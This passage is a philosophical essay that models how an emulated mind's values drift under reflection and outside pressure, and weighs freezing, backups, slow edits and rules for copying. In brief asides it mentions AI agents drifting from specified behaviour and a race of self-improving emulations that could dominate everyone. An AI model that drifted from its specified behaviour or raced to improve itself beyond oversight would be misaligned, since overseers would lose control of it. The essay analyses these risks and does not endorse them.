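Changing is clearly better than freezing when reflection is strong, and clearly worse when it is weak. The two policies are equally good when k is 0.025. In this version of the model, whichever policy is better in the long run is also better from the first day.

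The quality of the starting values matters as much as the rate of reflection. If the surgeon began at a distance of 0.3, freezing would hold her squared error at 0.09, which is lower than the 0.25 she would reach with strong reflection. If the planter began at a distance of 3, freezing would hold his squared error at 9, while even weak reflection would eventually reduce it to 2.5. So people with very bad values have the most to gain from staying free to change, but they may also be sure that their values are nearly perfect and so choose to freeze them.

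These figures are averages. Even with strong reflection, the surgeon would end up further from the right values than her frozen self about 5 per cent of the time. With weak reflection, she would end up closer about 47 per cent of the time, even though freezing is better on average. Someone who cares most about avoiding a disaster might therefore freeze a mind that would probably improve.

### When something pushes in one direction

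Random disturbances partly cancel out over time, but an employer who keeps rewarding the same attitude produces a steady pull. A pull of strength b adds (b/k)² to the long-run squared error. With strong reflection, a pull of 0.05 doubles the surgeon's squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. A pull of 0.1 raises it to 1.25, which makes freezing the better policy.

Losing the ability to reflect does the most damage when there is also a pull. Halving k from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the error from random disturbances, from 0.25 to 0.5, but quadruples the error from a pull of 0.05, from 0.25 to 1.

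A pull can also look helpful for years before it does harm. Imagine that the surgeon starts out too sensitive to brief pain, at a distance of 1 from the right balance, and that her hospital steadily rewards calm with a pull of 0.15 in the opposite direction. With strong reflection, her expected squared error falls to about 0.16 after five years. She has visibly improved, so a review at that point would recommend that the hospital keep rewarding calm. But the hospital continues to do so after she has reached the right balance, and after about 14 years her values are worse than if they had been frozen. In the long run, her expected squared error is 2.5.

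### What the model takes for granted

The largest assumption is that there are right values to approach. If different ways of idealising the surgeon lead to different values, a subjectivist has no single set of values to measure distance from.

The model also assumes that reflection takes her towards the right values. There is some formal support for valuing reflection. In standard decision theory, a rational person can't expect to choose worse by looking at free and relevant evidence first. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem about refining one's values. They also find that when several people refine their values, situations where one person's gain is another's loss typically become ones where they can all gain. Two surgeons might fight over the same Monday operating slot until one realises that she wants the quiet morning and the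 other that he wants the experienced nurse who works then. But drift isn't always refinement, and someone who has grown numb to pain makes fewer distinctions than before, so the theorem doesn't show that her changes are worth having.

Reflection might also lead steadily towards the wrong place. *Path-Integral Description of Stochastic Mechanics* (2026) points out that describing this process as returning to some point m is mathematically equivalent to describing it as returning to zero while a constant force pushes it away. So watching the surgeon's values change wouldn't tell us whether she was reflecting towards a mistaken ideal or towards the right one under pressure from her hospital. The remedies would differ, though, because stronger reflection would help her resist the hospital but would take her to a mistaken ideal sooner.

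*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same equation for AI agents that drift away from specified behaviour. Developers can compare what the agents do with a written contract, but nobody has one for the surgeon's values. She could run many copies from one backup and measure how quickly they spread apart and whether they later stop spreading, which would help her estimate s² and k. But she couldn't tell from the copies how far the point they gathered around was from the right one.

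The model leaves out sudden disasters, such as an edit that leaves a mind caring only about chess. It also treats k as fixed, although an edit could reduce it. Both omissions make freedom look safer than it is. The model also omits what a mind loses simply by being unable to change, which makes freezing look better than it is. It is still useful for comparing policies between a complete freeze and complete freedom.

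### Changing slowly

Slowing disturbances and reflection equally delays the long-run error without reducing it. At half speed, s² and k are both halved, so the surgeon takes twice as long to reach the same error.

Making fewer edits helps if she still reflects as much as before. Suppose each edit adds 0.05 to the variance and k is 0.1. With five edits a year, her long-run squared error is 1.25, and she would do better to freeze her values. With one edit a year, the error is 0.25, and she also has a year to find out what each edit did.

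Smaller edits can also help. If side effects are random and proportional to the size of the edit, ten small edits add only a tenth as much variance as one edit ten times the size, because some of the errors cancel out. But they won't cancel if every cut in her distress also dulls her empathy a little. Ten losses that may each be too small for her to notice then add up to a large one. Approving each step wouldn't protect her either, just as it didn't protect the emulation who gave up most of her concern for strangers.

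A slow schedule can also miss harm that takes longer to appear than the gap between edits. If a change makes people bitter after six years, a surgeon who edits herself once a year will have made five more changes before the bitterness appears. She may then have no idea which change caused it.

### Keeping a way back

With a backup, a bad change need not be permanent. In the model, if an observer restored the surgeon's original values whenever she drifted further from the right ones than she was at the start, her squared error would never exceed 1. She could improve as much as reflection allowed and would never be worse off than if her values had been frozen.

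No real observer can measure that distance. Koch lists three precautions that don't require it: analysing a modification without running it, running it in an isolated environment, and predicting its effects with a model. But each depends on the examiner's criterion, so a hospital that tests for speed and steady hands will always approve the calm surgeon.

Trials on copies are also likely to miss rare harms. If an edit drives one mind in 200 mad, a trial with 100 copies has about a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. More copies would make the harm easier to detect, but the ones that went mad would suffer. Some kinds of madness might also take decades to develop, though a trial could look for them by running the copies faster than real time.

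Restoring a backup erases whatever the surgeon has learned since she made it, including things that made her better. The longer she waits, the more she has to lose by going back. She might prefer to reverse only the edit and keep her memories, but that may not restore her old values. She will have spent years forming habits and friendships as a calm woman, so feeling distress again might make her a new person rather than the one she was before the edit.

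Reversing one part of a large change may have little effect on the behaviour one hoped to fix. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* reports an attempt to restore the activity of one gene in mice that lacked one copy of the whole Williams syndrome region. The mice did better on some tests of movement and sensation, but they remained unusually sociable. They had developed with both the deletion and the attempted restoration, so the experiment didn't test whether an adult brain can recover.

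### Improving judgement first

The surgeon could begin with capacity edits that help her reflect, such as a better memory for cases she got wrong, and leave content edits until later. The model supports this order, since doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve her long-run squared error to 0.125.

By contrast, the benefit of a content edit may not last. Suppose an edit gave her exactly the right values but left her with weak reflection. Her squared error would start at zero but still climb towards 2.5, because the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Strong reflection would also gradually correct a mistaken content edit, unless the edit had made the new value resistant to argument.

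The weakness of this policy is that capacity edits can do the most widespread damage, because memory, attention and empathy affect almost every judgement. Version C began with a memory upgrade. An edit meant to raise k could lower it, leaving the surgeon less able to discover the mistake.

Koch suggests a way to tell whether a mind has changed a particular rule or its way of learning. If only a rule has changed, the mind should behave differently in one area but learn new things much as before, whereas a change in how it learns should appear in several unfamiliar tasks. The surgeon could give edited and unedited copies some unfamiliar moral problems, correct a factual mistake in each, and see how readily they change their minds. This would show that an upgrade had altered more than her memory, but not whether the new way of learning was better, because a copy that changes its mind quickly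 may be open-minded or just too easily persuaded.

Better reasoning also won't help someone whose reflection leads in the wrong direction. A clever and patient follower of a violent sect may just work out its doctrines more thoroughly.

### Freezing the least understood parts

An emulation doesn't have to treat all its values alike. Suppose the surgeon's initial squared error of 1 is split equally between opinions she can discuss with colleagues and deep emotional tendencies she barely understands. Each half gains a variance of 0.025 a year, but k is 0.1 for the opinions and only 0.01 for the emotional tendencies.

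If she freezes everything, the total error stays at 1. If she lets everything change, the error in the opinions falls to 0.125 and the error in the emotional tendencies rises to 1.25, for a total of 1.375. If she freezes only the emotional tendencies, the total is 0.625, the lowest of the three. In general, it is better to freeze a value when its present error is probably smaller than the error it would drift towards, and otherwise to leave it free.

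The calculation assumes she can freeze her feelings without affecting her opinions. In a real brain, her opinions about pain depend partly on what she feels when she sees it. If her opinions changed for fifty years while her feelings stayed fixed, she might come to believe sincerely in a duty she could never bring herself to perform. She might also reject a good argument because her frozen feelings made its conclusion seem monstrous.

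A poorly understood value may also be badly wrong. The planter probably understood his contempt for the people he owned less well than his opinions about crops, so a cautious operator would have frozen the contempt. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the structures that matter most to values are among the hardest to model, freezing the parts of an emulation that researchers understand least could also preserve the errors they made in copying her.

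She could reduce this risk by forbidding direct edits to her emotional tendencies while still letting experience change them. But a faulty learning rule could go on changing them. Researchers would have to keep comparing her with living people and repair the rule as they learned more about the brain, and each repair would be a direct edit.

### Rules for copying

A mind that follows all of these policies may still lose out to minds that follow none. If cautious surgeons edit themselves once a year and reckless ones every day, hospitals may hire the reckless ones, who can then pay for more copies of themselves. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley warns of a race among emulations to improve themselves fastest, in which the winner could dominate everyone else.

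Dearnaley suggests forbidding most copying and self-improvement, or allowing them only under conditions such as a loss of mental privacy or close supervision by a trustworthy AI. He would also have all copies of one person share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, and use the money to compensate people who lose their livelihoods. He thinks a ban in one country would only move the work to another country or lead people to do it in secret.

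A tax would slow the spread of profitable values but wouldn't make those values more likely to be good. Making copies share a vote would limit the political power of a large family of them, but hospitals could still hire them. Supervision could do more, but the supervisors would need some idea of which changes to stop. If they judged by the values common among emulations at the time, they might approve changes that competition had already made popular.
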